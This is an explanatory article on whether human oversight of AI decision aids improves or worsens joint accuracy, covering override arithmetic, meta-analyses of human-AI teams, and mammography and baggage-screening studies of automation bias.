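# When Human Oversight of AI Makes Joint Decisions Worse

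## Who decides when a person supervises an AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having a person check what an AI system produces, and change it where needed, before anyone acts on it. In medicine, baggage screening, lending and criminal justice, this usually means that the system recommends an answer for each case and a person makes the final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this AI-as-advisor arrangement the dominant way of putting predictive AI to work alongside experts. Part of the case for it is legal and moral, because a court can hold a doctor to account but not a program. The European Union's AI Act accordingly requires human oversight in high-risk uses. The arrangement is also meant to serve a practical purpose, since people expect the human to catch the machine's mistakes. A good deal of evidence contradicts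 that expectation where the system is more accurate than its supervisor.

Researchers call the supervising person a "human in the loop". *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a person who keeps the discretion to override the AI's recommendations. The definition does not cover how well the person uses that discretion.

### From the AI's output to the final decision

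Take a radiologist who reads screening mammograms, X-ray images of the breasts of women who mostly have no symptoms. Software analyses the images and gives them a score for the level of suspicion. If the score is high enough, it also outlines the region that produced it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, illustrates this with the mammogram of a 71-year-old woman, her tumour outlined and scored. The radiologist examines the outlined region and the rest of the image, perhaps also the woman's earlier mammograms, which some AI systems do not use. Then comes the decision: call the woman back for further tests, or send her home until the next round. The score triggers nothing by itself. (Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every examination, but each of them faces the same choice.)

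An airport baggage screener makes the same kind of decision much faster. Software raises an alarm if something in a bag's X-ray image resembles a weapon or a bomb, and the screener looks at the image and either clears the bag or sends it to be searched by hand. In a laboratory version of the task, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave participants as little as 4.5 seconds per image. The screener also has to look at images that raise no alarm, and can override the software by sending one of those bags to be searched. A screener who clears a bag despite an alarm will seldom learn whether the alarm was right.

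In both jobs the person sees the AI's output before settling on an answer. Schoeffer and colleagues call this concurrent assistance, and contrast it with a sequential design in which the person first commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise. Experiments with a concurrent design are closer to most real work, but they don't show what the person would have decided alone. A sequential design does show this, though people may stick to an answer because they have already given it.

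### Four ways a case can end

The AI's output can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or override it. Suppose the software outlines a real tumour on a patient's scan. If the radiologist recalls the patient, she has accepted a correct output. If she dismisses the mark as harmless tissue, she has made an *unnecessary override*, and the patient goes home with a cancer that the system had found. Now suppose the outlined region is harmless. If the radiologist dismisses it, she has made a *corrective override*. If she recalls the patient because of the mark, but would have read the image correctly without it, she has shown *over-reliance*, also called automation bias.

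Over-reliance covers only errors that the person would or could have avoided alone. A radiologist who accepts the software's misreading of an image has not over-relied on it if no radiologist could have read the image correctly. A corrective override must end in the right answer. Rejecting a wrong answer is enough when the question is yes-or-no, but a doctor choosing among several diagnoses can replace one wrong answer with another.

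Schoeffer and colleagues turn the four outcomes into simple bookkeeping for yes-or-no decisions. Left alone, the AI would have been right in every case where the person accepted a correct output and in every case of unnecessary override. Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when person and AI work together, counts the correct acceptances and the corrective overrides. Subtract one from the other and what remains is

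team accuracy − AI accuracy = corrective overrides − unnecessary overrides,

with each term a share of all cases. Wrong outputs that the person accepts do not appear in the difference at all. A supervisor who accepted everything would score exactly what the AI scores: useless as a check, but harmless to accuracy.

Berger and colleagues pooled over 41,000 yes-or-no judgments from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. Person and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI contradicted the person and was right, and people then adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In 13% of all cases, it contradicted the person and was wrong, and people then kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. That works out to roughly 14 unnecessary overrides in every hundred cases, 10 corrective ones, and fewer than three cases of over-reliance. On these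 figures, people mostly kept their own answers when the AI disagreed, which lost somewhat more correct answers than it saved. The pool mixes dermatologists with online crowd workers and includes a task (sorting book reviews into positive and negative) where unaided people beat the AI, so the average doesn't predict results at a particular clinic or airport.

### Hits, false alarms and rare targets

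In a detection task, such as looking for a tumour or a bomb, the type of error matters. If the target is present, an alarm is a *hit* and no alarm is a *miss*. If the target is absent, an alarm is a *false alarm* and no alarm is a *correct rejection*. The same terms apply to the person's decisions.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied a commercial system to images that ten Norwegian breast centres had taken between 2004 and 2021. One of its analyses treated the 3% of examinations with the highest suspicion scores as positive. The following table counts those examinations as alarms, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the 3%.

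| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5,215 hits | 2,574 misses | 7,789 |
| No cancer | about 25,300 false alarms | about 984,100 correct rejections | 1,009,419 |
| Total | about 30,500 | about 986,700 | 1,017,208 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all cases in which the target is present, here 7,789 out of 1,017,208, or just under 0.8%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are true, here 5,215 out of about 30,500, or 17%. About five in six alarms are therefore false, even though the system raises a false alarm on only 2.5% of the examinations without cancer. This happens because those examinations outnumber the ones with cancer by about 130 to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. A radiologist who dismissed most of these alarms would be doing her job, but it is difficult to tell which ones to dismiss.

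The misses include most of the 1,812 "interval" cancers, which were found between screening rounds. Some of these cancers may not have been visible when the image was taken.

The alarm threshold is also a choice, and whoever sets it decides how often the person at the screen will see a false alarm. The same software computes a second score, meant to pick out examinations that are safely negative, and the 70% that look safest on it still contain 732 of the cancers. If the remaining 30% count as alarms, the hits rise to 7,057, but the false alarms rise to nearly 300,000 and the positive predictive value falls to little more than 2%.

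Accuracy is also a misleading measure when targets are rare. The system in the table is right on about 97% of examinations. A system that never raised an alarm would be right on more than 99%, but it would miss every cancer. A team's accuracy in screening therefore means little unless its misses and false alarms are counted separately.

### From faulty machines to doubtful supervisors

The older research on this subject comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of it began with the fear that people would follow a faulty machine. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers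 and lost much of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley named both faults in 1997. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. In the AI-as-advisor arrangement, misuse is over-reliance and disuse is unnecessary overrides. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which they blamed on designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the target is, the same problem as in the Norwegian table. Their third term, *abuse*, refers to designers and managers automating a task without regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in charge.

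Whether over-reliance or unnecessary overrides do more harm depends on how accurate the system is. If it is right in 70 cases out of 100, a careful supervisor has 30 errors to catch. If it is right in 95, the supervisor has only five errors to catch and could wrongly override any of the 95 correct answers. As systems improve, supervisors have fewer chances to over-rely on them and more chances to override them unnecessarily, even if people's habits do not change.

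Whether AI outperforms the people who supervise it depends on the task and on how researchers measure performance. For mammography, *ESR Essentials* cites one system that did better than 61% of 101 radiologists. It also cites a systematic review of studies in which radiologists read a test set of mammograms. In those studies, the AI had a 0.87 probability of ranking a random cancer case above a random healthy one, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists. But the two performed about equally when the AI was compared with decisions radiologists had made in routine screening.

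### The "badbetter" thesis

Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey state the modern form of the worry in the title of their 2025 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems*, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. A related In-Mind article for general readers, *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, sets out the argument using the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which it translates as "to badbetter" and which means to make something worse by trying to improve it. The article focuses on what happens when the AI is right and the human disagrees, whereas the older question was what happens when the AI is wrong.

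When an AI is more accurate than a person alone, the pair often does better than the person but worse than the AI. In-Mind lists five fields in which studies have found this: medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching (judging whether two photographs show the same person), sports betting and the detection of fake online reviews. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) had already noted that pairs did worse than the AI at choosing medical treatments and predicting loan defaults. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same shortfall on average across studies in which the AI outperformed the person.

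Many evaluations leave out the comparison with the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether human oversight makes decisions worse. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. Of the women they recalled, 17.9% had cancer with AI support and 14.9% without it. This is a success for radiologists working with AI, even allowing that they chose when to use it. It is also compatible with the thesis that oversight can make joint decisions worse, because the study did not test whether the AI alone would have done better or worse than either group.

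In-Mind also predicts that the gap between what the AI could achieve and what the pair achieves will widen as AI improves. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, offers some support. It varied the reliability of a diagnostic aid and the difficulty of the task, and found that people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. It measured efficiency against the best possible use of the aid, a stricter standard than the aid's own accuracy.

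The reasons people override AI systems too often are much less certain than the fact that they do. In-Mind offers three, introduced with "We think". The one it ranks highest is a need to feel useful: the person responsible for the decision wants to contribute to it, and rubber-stamping feels wrong. The other two are that people underestimate how accurate the systems are, even when shown the statistics, and that they discount advice from a machine that they would accept from a human. All three hypotheses predict too many overrides, so counting overrides cannot distinguish between them. Testing them requires experiments that separately vary responsibility, information about accuracy, and the source of the advice.

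According to *To Trust or to Think*, the leading explanation for weak human-AI teams in 2021 was nearly the opposite, that people trust the AI too much. Excess trust can explain why a team does no better than the AI, since nobody corrects its errors, but by the accounting above it cannot explain why a team does worse, because that requires people to override the AI unnecessarily.

The experiments themselves may also exaggerate the problem. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Rieger and Onnasch, argues this after re-examining the 74 studies in the meta-analysis. Participants typically had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the studies had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People who never find out when the AI was right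 can hardly learn when to defer to it. Results tended to be better in the studies with feedback, but the evidence was tentative, and none of the 74 had varied feedback experimentally. The objection applies less to real screening work, where a radiologist may wait years to learn of a missed cancer and a baggage screener may never learn of a missed bomb.

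## How to tell whether the human adds or subtracts accuracy

To judge whether a supervisor improves an AI's decisions, researchers need to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on comparable cases. Leaving one out can change the conclusion. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors worked through diagnostic cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports median scores of 74% for doctors alone and 76% for doctors with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Without that last score, the model would appear to have little to offer.

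### Better than the person or better than both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish *human augmentation*, in which the team beats the person alone, from *human-AI synergy*, in which the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Other researchers call synergy "complementarity". Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of a set of images, the software on 93%, and the two together on 91%. The team is 11 points more accurate than the radiologist alone, which is augmentation, but there is no synergy because adding the radiologist lowered the software's accuracy by two points.

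Augmentation is a sensible measure where law or ethics rule out letting the AI decide alone. Where the AI may decide alone, the team has to be more accurate than both the human and the AI to be worth using, because anyone who cares only about accuracy could otherwise use the better of the two by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues originally called augmentation "weak synergy". A referee objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that Google and Photoshop would pass the same test, because nearly any useful tool improves its user's work.

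The AI's accuracy on its own is usually the easiest to measure, since researchers can run the software on the same cases and score its outputs. Measuring people's accuracy on their own takes more planning, because unless they commit to an answer before they see the AI's, it requires a separate group, or a separate batch of cases, without the AI. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports Vaccaro's advice that organisations run randomised experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have.

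### The break-even ratio

Take a yes-or-no task in which the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person overrides a share *p* of the right outputs and a share *q* of the wrong ones. Adding the correct acceptances to the corrective overrides gives

team accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q.

The AI alone would have scored *a*. The team scores higher only if the corrective overrides, (1 − a)q, outnumber the unnecessary ones, ap. Dividing both by p(1 − a) turns this into a condition on the person's behaviour:

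q / p > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*. To add accuracy, the person must be more than this many times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The ratio equals the odds that the AI is right, so it rises steeply as the AI gets more accurate.

Suppose the AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 930 (93%) right and 70 wrong. Its supervisor overrides 5% of the right outputs (46.5 on average) and 40% of the wrong ones (28). The team is right in 930 − 46.5 + 28 = 911.5 cases, or about 91.2%. This supervisor is skilled, since she is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The team still does worse than the AI alone because the break-even ratio is 13.3 (930 / 70). To break even, she would have to catch about two-thirds of the errors or override only about 3% of the right outputs.

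Equivalently, on a yes-or-no task, the person adds accuracy if more than half of her overrides are right. Here 28 out of 74.5 are right, or 38%. A hospital could apply this test without knowing *a*, *p* or *q*, as long as it eventually learned the right answer in the cases where its doctors overrode the software. In the pool that Berger, Analytis and colleagues assembled, about ten of every 24 overrides were right.

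The following table applies the formula to AI systems of different accuracy. The third column is for a hypothetical supervisor who catches every error, and the fourth is for the supervisor from the example.

| AI accuracy | Break-even ratio | Share of right outputs that a perfect error-catcher could override before doing harm | Team accuracy if p = 5% and q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 25% | 84.0% |
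| 93% | 13.3 | 7.5% | about 91.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% | about 94.5% |

Without changing her habits, the supervisor in the last column adds four points to the accuracy of the weakest system and takes more than four from the strongest. In practice, *p* and *q* are unlikely to stay fixed as the AI improves. Its remaining errors may be subtler, or so absurd that anybody would notice them, and supervisors may learn to intervene less. The ratio a person can reach also depends on whether she and the AI tend to fail on the same cases. Her own accuracy isn't in the formula, so what she knows that the AI doesn't can affect the result only through her choice of which outputs to override.

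High accuracy also makes *q* hard to measure. If an AI is right 99% of the time, 1,000 cases contain only about ten errors. A supervisor who catches four of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 70%, and where it falls in that range could determine whether she improves or reduces accuracy.

### More than two answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, the formula also needs *r*, the share of overridden errors that the person replaces with the right answer. Team accuracy becomes a(1 − p) + (1 − a)qr, and the break-even ratio becomes a / ((1 − a)r). If the supervisor in the example picks the right replacement half the time, she corrects 14 errors instead of 28, and the other 14 overrides don't change the score. Team accuracy falls to about 89.8%, and her break-even ratio doubles to nearly 27.

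This method of counting does not work for numerical estimates, such as the price of a house, because a person can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. Researchers score the result by its distance from the truth.

### What 106 experiments found

The largest test of complementarity that measures people alone, the AI alone and the combination is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pools earlier experiments. They searched three databases for studies published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023, and kept those that reported all three measurements. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, since many experiments had several conditions or measures. More than 95% of the systems used the AI-as-advisor arrangement.

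The experiments measured performance in different units, so the meta-analysis converts each result to *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means the team did worse than the baseline.

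| Comparisons | Effect sizes | Team against the better of the two | Team against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

On average, AI helped people, but the human-AI teams performed worse than the better partner alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The teams still beat the weaker partner by a wide margin.

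The results most relevant to human oversight are those split by whether the person or the AI performed better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation when the AI was stronger, but when the person was stronger, the team outperformed either one alone. A referee asked for separate analyses of these two groups, which found nearly the same loss (−0.53) and a slightly smaller gain (+0.39).

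Decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, showed a loss. Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed a gain, but with only 34 effect sizes the interval ran from −0.09 to +0.48, so there may have been no gain. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output had no detectable effect.

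Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people three classification tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of about the same accuracy. On fake hotel reviews, adding people lowered accuracy from the AI's 73% to 69%; people alone were right 55% of the time. On photographs of birds, adding people raised accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%; people alone were right 81% of the time.

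Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. The formula supports part of this. The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, so a higher bar cannot explain the poor result on hotel reviews. The difference must come from how well people chose which answers to override or what to replace them with. On the bird photographs, the AI made 27 errors per hundred cases and the team was 17 points more accurate, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. On the hotel reviews, unnecessary overrides outnumbered corrective ones by four per hundred cases. People could spot fake reviews only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

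The results also vary widely around the averages. Among the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both partners in 140, or 44%. Real differences between experiments, rather than sampling error, accounted for 97.7% of the variation in the results, according to a standard index of heterogeneity. The average loss is therefore a poor forecast for any particular clinic or airport.

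### Whether newer AI changes the result

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used AI systems that are now old, and 65 of the effect sizes came from set-ups in which researchers simulated the AI's outputs instead of using a working AI. The supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reports that teams scored −0.59 against the better of the two partners with simple statistical models and −0.02 with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. By year of publication, the average rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to about zero in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023.

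This apparent progress may reflect the tasks that researchers chose. On average, teams beat the AI alone by 0.61 in the deep-learning studies but fell short of it by 0.32 in the studies with simpler models. If the AI was more often the weaker partner in the newer studies, the loss would disappear without people getting any better at supervising an AI stronger than they are.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to search for papers, select them and extract the data, with results up to 26 October 2026. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection, human-AI teams outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. But the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with an effect size of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding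 eight outlying experiments shrank this loss to −0.20.

This is good evidence that the shortfall was not limited to primitive classifiers. However, it rests on only 171 of the collection's 1,955 effect sizes, because the others came without a measurement of the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI agent from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions it rechecked at the first screening and 83% at the full reading. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models in it are older than those people use now.

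One finding from 2024 looks weaker in the new data. Adding generative AI improved on the person alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. When the person is stronger, complementarity requires the pair to outperform the person alone, and having the stronger human may not be enough to achieve that.

The best counter-evidence comes from people who could talk to the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5% right alone and GPT-4o got 71% right alone, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People also did better with Llama-3.1-8B than alone, even though that model got only 39% right by itself. With GPT-4o, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions and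 from right to wrong on 8.6%.

This is complementarity with an AI that was stronger than the average participant, which is unexpected given the 2024 split. But in a conversation, unlike in the AI-as-advisor arrangement, a person can do more than accept or override the model's answer. They can question the model, supply a missing step and get a better answer than it would have given unprompted.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not reply to it. Almost all of these people's gains came from deferring to the AI when it was right. They captured only 21–38% of what they would have gained by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. An airport screener facing an alarm is in a situation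 much closer to this than to a conversation.

### Picking the better of two noisy scores

Both meta-analyses compare the team in each experiment with either the person or the AI, whichever had the higher average, and this can make the team look worse than it is. Every measured average contains some luck, and the higher of two tends to be the luckier. Suppose the person and the AI are both truly right 75% of the time, and each measurement has an independent standard error of three points. The higher of the two scores will average about 76.7%, so a team that is also truly right 75% of the time will look, on average, about 1.7 points worse than the better partner.

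The bias is largest when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, and it shrinks as the gap between them grows. With people at 55% and the AI at 73%, chance will rarely change which one scores higher. The objection therefore applies more to the overall figure of −0.23 than to the loss of −0.54 where the AI was stronger, though even that group will include some experiments in which the AI scored higher only by chance.

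Small test sets make the problem worse. Some experiments in the 2024 collection used 500 distinct images, and others used as few as 15. If an AI's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about two percentage points with 500 images and 11 with 15. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their model weights experiments by the variation between participants and ignores the variation between test items. Some of this error cancels out when all three conditions use the same images, because an easy batch raises every score.

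The noise can also make the team look more accurate than it is. In the original analysis of the fixed-advice dataset, teams were more accurate on average than either people or the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the data, treating the questions as a random sample from a larger set. The result held for two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of a text, but not for questions from a law-school admission test, where the teams' apparent advantage may have been specific to the questions used.

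Comparing every team with the AI alone, whichever partner was stronger, avoids this bias. In the 2024 data, the average difference is then +0.30 in the team's favour, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.62, so there is no sign that adding a person to an AI lowers performance in general. But that average includes many experiments in which the AI was the weaker partner, so it is weak evidence about supervising a stronger AI. A better design would use one batch of cases to identify the stronger partner and another to compare that partner with the team.

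Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, is a smaller worry. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it in the comparison with the better partner, and argue that it would favour studies in which teamwork succeeded. They did find signs of it in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. They did not correct for it because, they say, many correction methods distort the results. The main estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single experiment or paper they left out.

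### Lay participants and missing feedback

Many of the people in these experiments were not professionals. Crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task, took part in the experiments behind 164 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 collection. Compared with the better partner working alone, their teams did somewhat worse (−0.29) than other teams (−0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant. Teams with experts and teams with non-experts had the same average, −0.23. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which suggests that results from crowdworkers may understate what professionals would gain. But those gains are measured against people working without AI, so they don't show whether professionals using AI would do better than the AI alone.

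Research on clinicians gives little reason to think that expertise removes the shortfall. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at studies that compared clinicians alone, a language model alone, and the two together. They found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. A review of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance but that clinicians and AI rarely achieve full complementarity.

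The lack of feedback may distort the results more than the choice of participants. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) compared studies with and without feedback in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the published version of the re-examination of the 74 studies. Studies with feedback averaged +0.12 against the better partner, and studies without it averaged −0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI explained its outputs, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help little, or even mislead, if people never find out whether they led to the right answer.

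The +0.30 figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and the evidence is correlational. Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue that some experiments in this field give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. Unnecessary overrides in such experiments are weak evidence of bias.

### Errors that cost more than others

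A supervisor can exceed the break-even ratio and still do great harm when some errors are far worse than others. With the Norwegian mammography software, a radiologist who dismissed every alarm without looking would easily exceed it. She would make about 25,300 corrective overrides and 5,215 unnecessary ones, but each unnecessary override would dismiss a cancer that the software had found.

The formula can weight each override by the harm it prevents or causes. Dismissing every alarm would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer were less than about five times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, which hardly anyone believes. A supervisor who lowers accuracy can still reduce total harm. In the example with 1,000 cases, her 28 corrective overrides would outweigh her 46.5 unnecessary ones if the average error she prevented did at least 1.7 times as much harm as the average error she introduced.

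One of the journal's referees raised this point about the first version of the 2024 meta-analysis. The referee argued in the *Peer Review Information* that people supervise algorithms in high-stakes work to guard against rare failures and unusual cases, and that a comparison of average performance can't capture this benefit. Even an error rate of 0.1%, the referee noted, could cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point applied to many of the studies they had analysed. They added a passage accepting that it may be worth including a person who lowers average performance but reduces the number of rare, very harmful errors. The passage also proposes measures that count the expected loss from each kind of error.

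The reply does not establish whether people catch the serious errors. A supervisor who notices an absurd dosage that the software missed may prevent enough harm to outweigh many needless interventions. One who overrides at random will miss most of the dangerous errors and introduce new ones. To tell them apart, a study has to record which errors people corrected and how much harm each would have done, because average accuracy does not measure either.

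## Over-reliance: accepting the AI's mistakes

A supervisor can let an AI's mistakes through in two ways. The usual formal definition of automation bias, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, covers both. In an *omission error*, the person fails to notice a problem because the system did not detect it. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong alarm or recommendation. A radiologist makes an omission error if she overlooks a visible tumour that the software left unmarked, and a commission error if she recalls a healthy woman because the software outlined harmless tissue. Either error counts as over-reliance only if she would or could have read the image correctly without the software.

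### Deferring to a better judge

Suppose a radiologist and her software disagree about 100 images, and the software is right about 75 of them. If she can't tell which 75, her best policy is to defer every time. She will then overrule her own correct answer 25 times, and each case fits the definition of over-reliance, but if she never deferred she would be wrong 75 times. Deferring is a mistake only where she had some sign that the software was wrong, such as an earlier mammogram that it had not used.

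In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object to terms like "over-reliance" and "complacency", partly because they blame the person for what may be a rational adaptation. In the Norwegian screening data, about one in 130 examinations involved a cancer, but only about one in 380 of the unflagged ones did. A radiologist with limited time has good reason to look harder at the flagged examinations, even if she then misses a few cancers in the others that she would have found without the AI.

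They also describe errors that don't involve reliance. Ruling out false alarms takes time, so a radiologist may not finish searching the rest of the image. She may also unnecessarily override a correct mark because it sits in a cluster of obviously false ones. Telling her to trust the software less would not help with either problem. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that measures used in clinical AI research, such as trust and reliance, often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians.

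A person can also agree with a wrong answer by coincidence. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in about half, chosen at random. When the assistant's favoured diagnosis was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8% of the time if not.

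About 70% of the agreement with wrong diagnoses might therefore have happened without the assistant. The other 17 percentage points may be over-reliance, but that difference was not statistically significant. If the study had counted only how often doctors accepted wrong outputs, the whole 55.8% would have looked like automation bias. With the assistant, the doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

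### Cancers that the software missed

The classic evidence on omission errors comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 British readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. They deliberately included many cases on which CAD had failed. It had marked the right place on 10 of the cancers, only the wrong places on 11, and nothing on 9. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial, in which it had left only one or two cancers unmarked in each set of 60 cases. The researchers did not warn them that it would now do worse.

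The readers recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 others to judge the same images without CAD.

| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

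Six experienced readers then re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. Their judgments suggested that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the images. When the researchers repeated the comparison without those six, the gap on unmarked cancers remained, at 33% with CAD and 54% without.

The missing marks probably don't account for the whole gap. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the nine-point difference on correctly marked cancers, it could also explain nine of the 25 points on unmarked ones. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they recruited the second group only after seeing the first group's results. But the group with CAD had more radiologists (12 of 20, against six of 19), so it's unlikely to have done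 worse because its readers were less qualified.

In the earlier trial, where the software failed less often, CAD did not significantly change average performance. Alberdi and colleagues warned in a 2009 paper that such an average can hide opposite effects, since CAD reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors. Similarly, a tool could lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age.

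*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with modern AI and compared the same readers with and without it. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial system. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers recalled for further tests fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Every reader used the AI second, so the order could have affected the results, although any memory of the images should have helped the readers.

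When reading 14 healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with AI and 21% without it, which is the opposite of a commission error. One explanation is that a low suspicion score reassures readers even when it comes with a mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and only two did with it.

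### Searching less, or seeing and dismissing

People may make omission errors because they search less carefully when the software raises no alarm. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found some support for this. On cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. That seems too small to explain why recalls of those cancers fell by nearly half. Fixations were also 0.02 seconds shorter with AI, but the conference abstract reports this for the wrongly marked healthy cases and AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers.

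When AI leads people to search less, their decisions don't necessarily get worse. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Jessie Gommers and colleagues in the Netherlands found that radiologists using AI looked longer at the areas it had flagged and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately.

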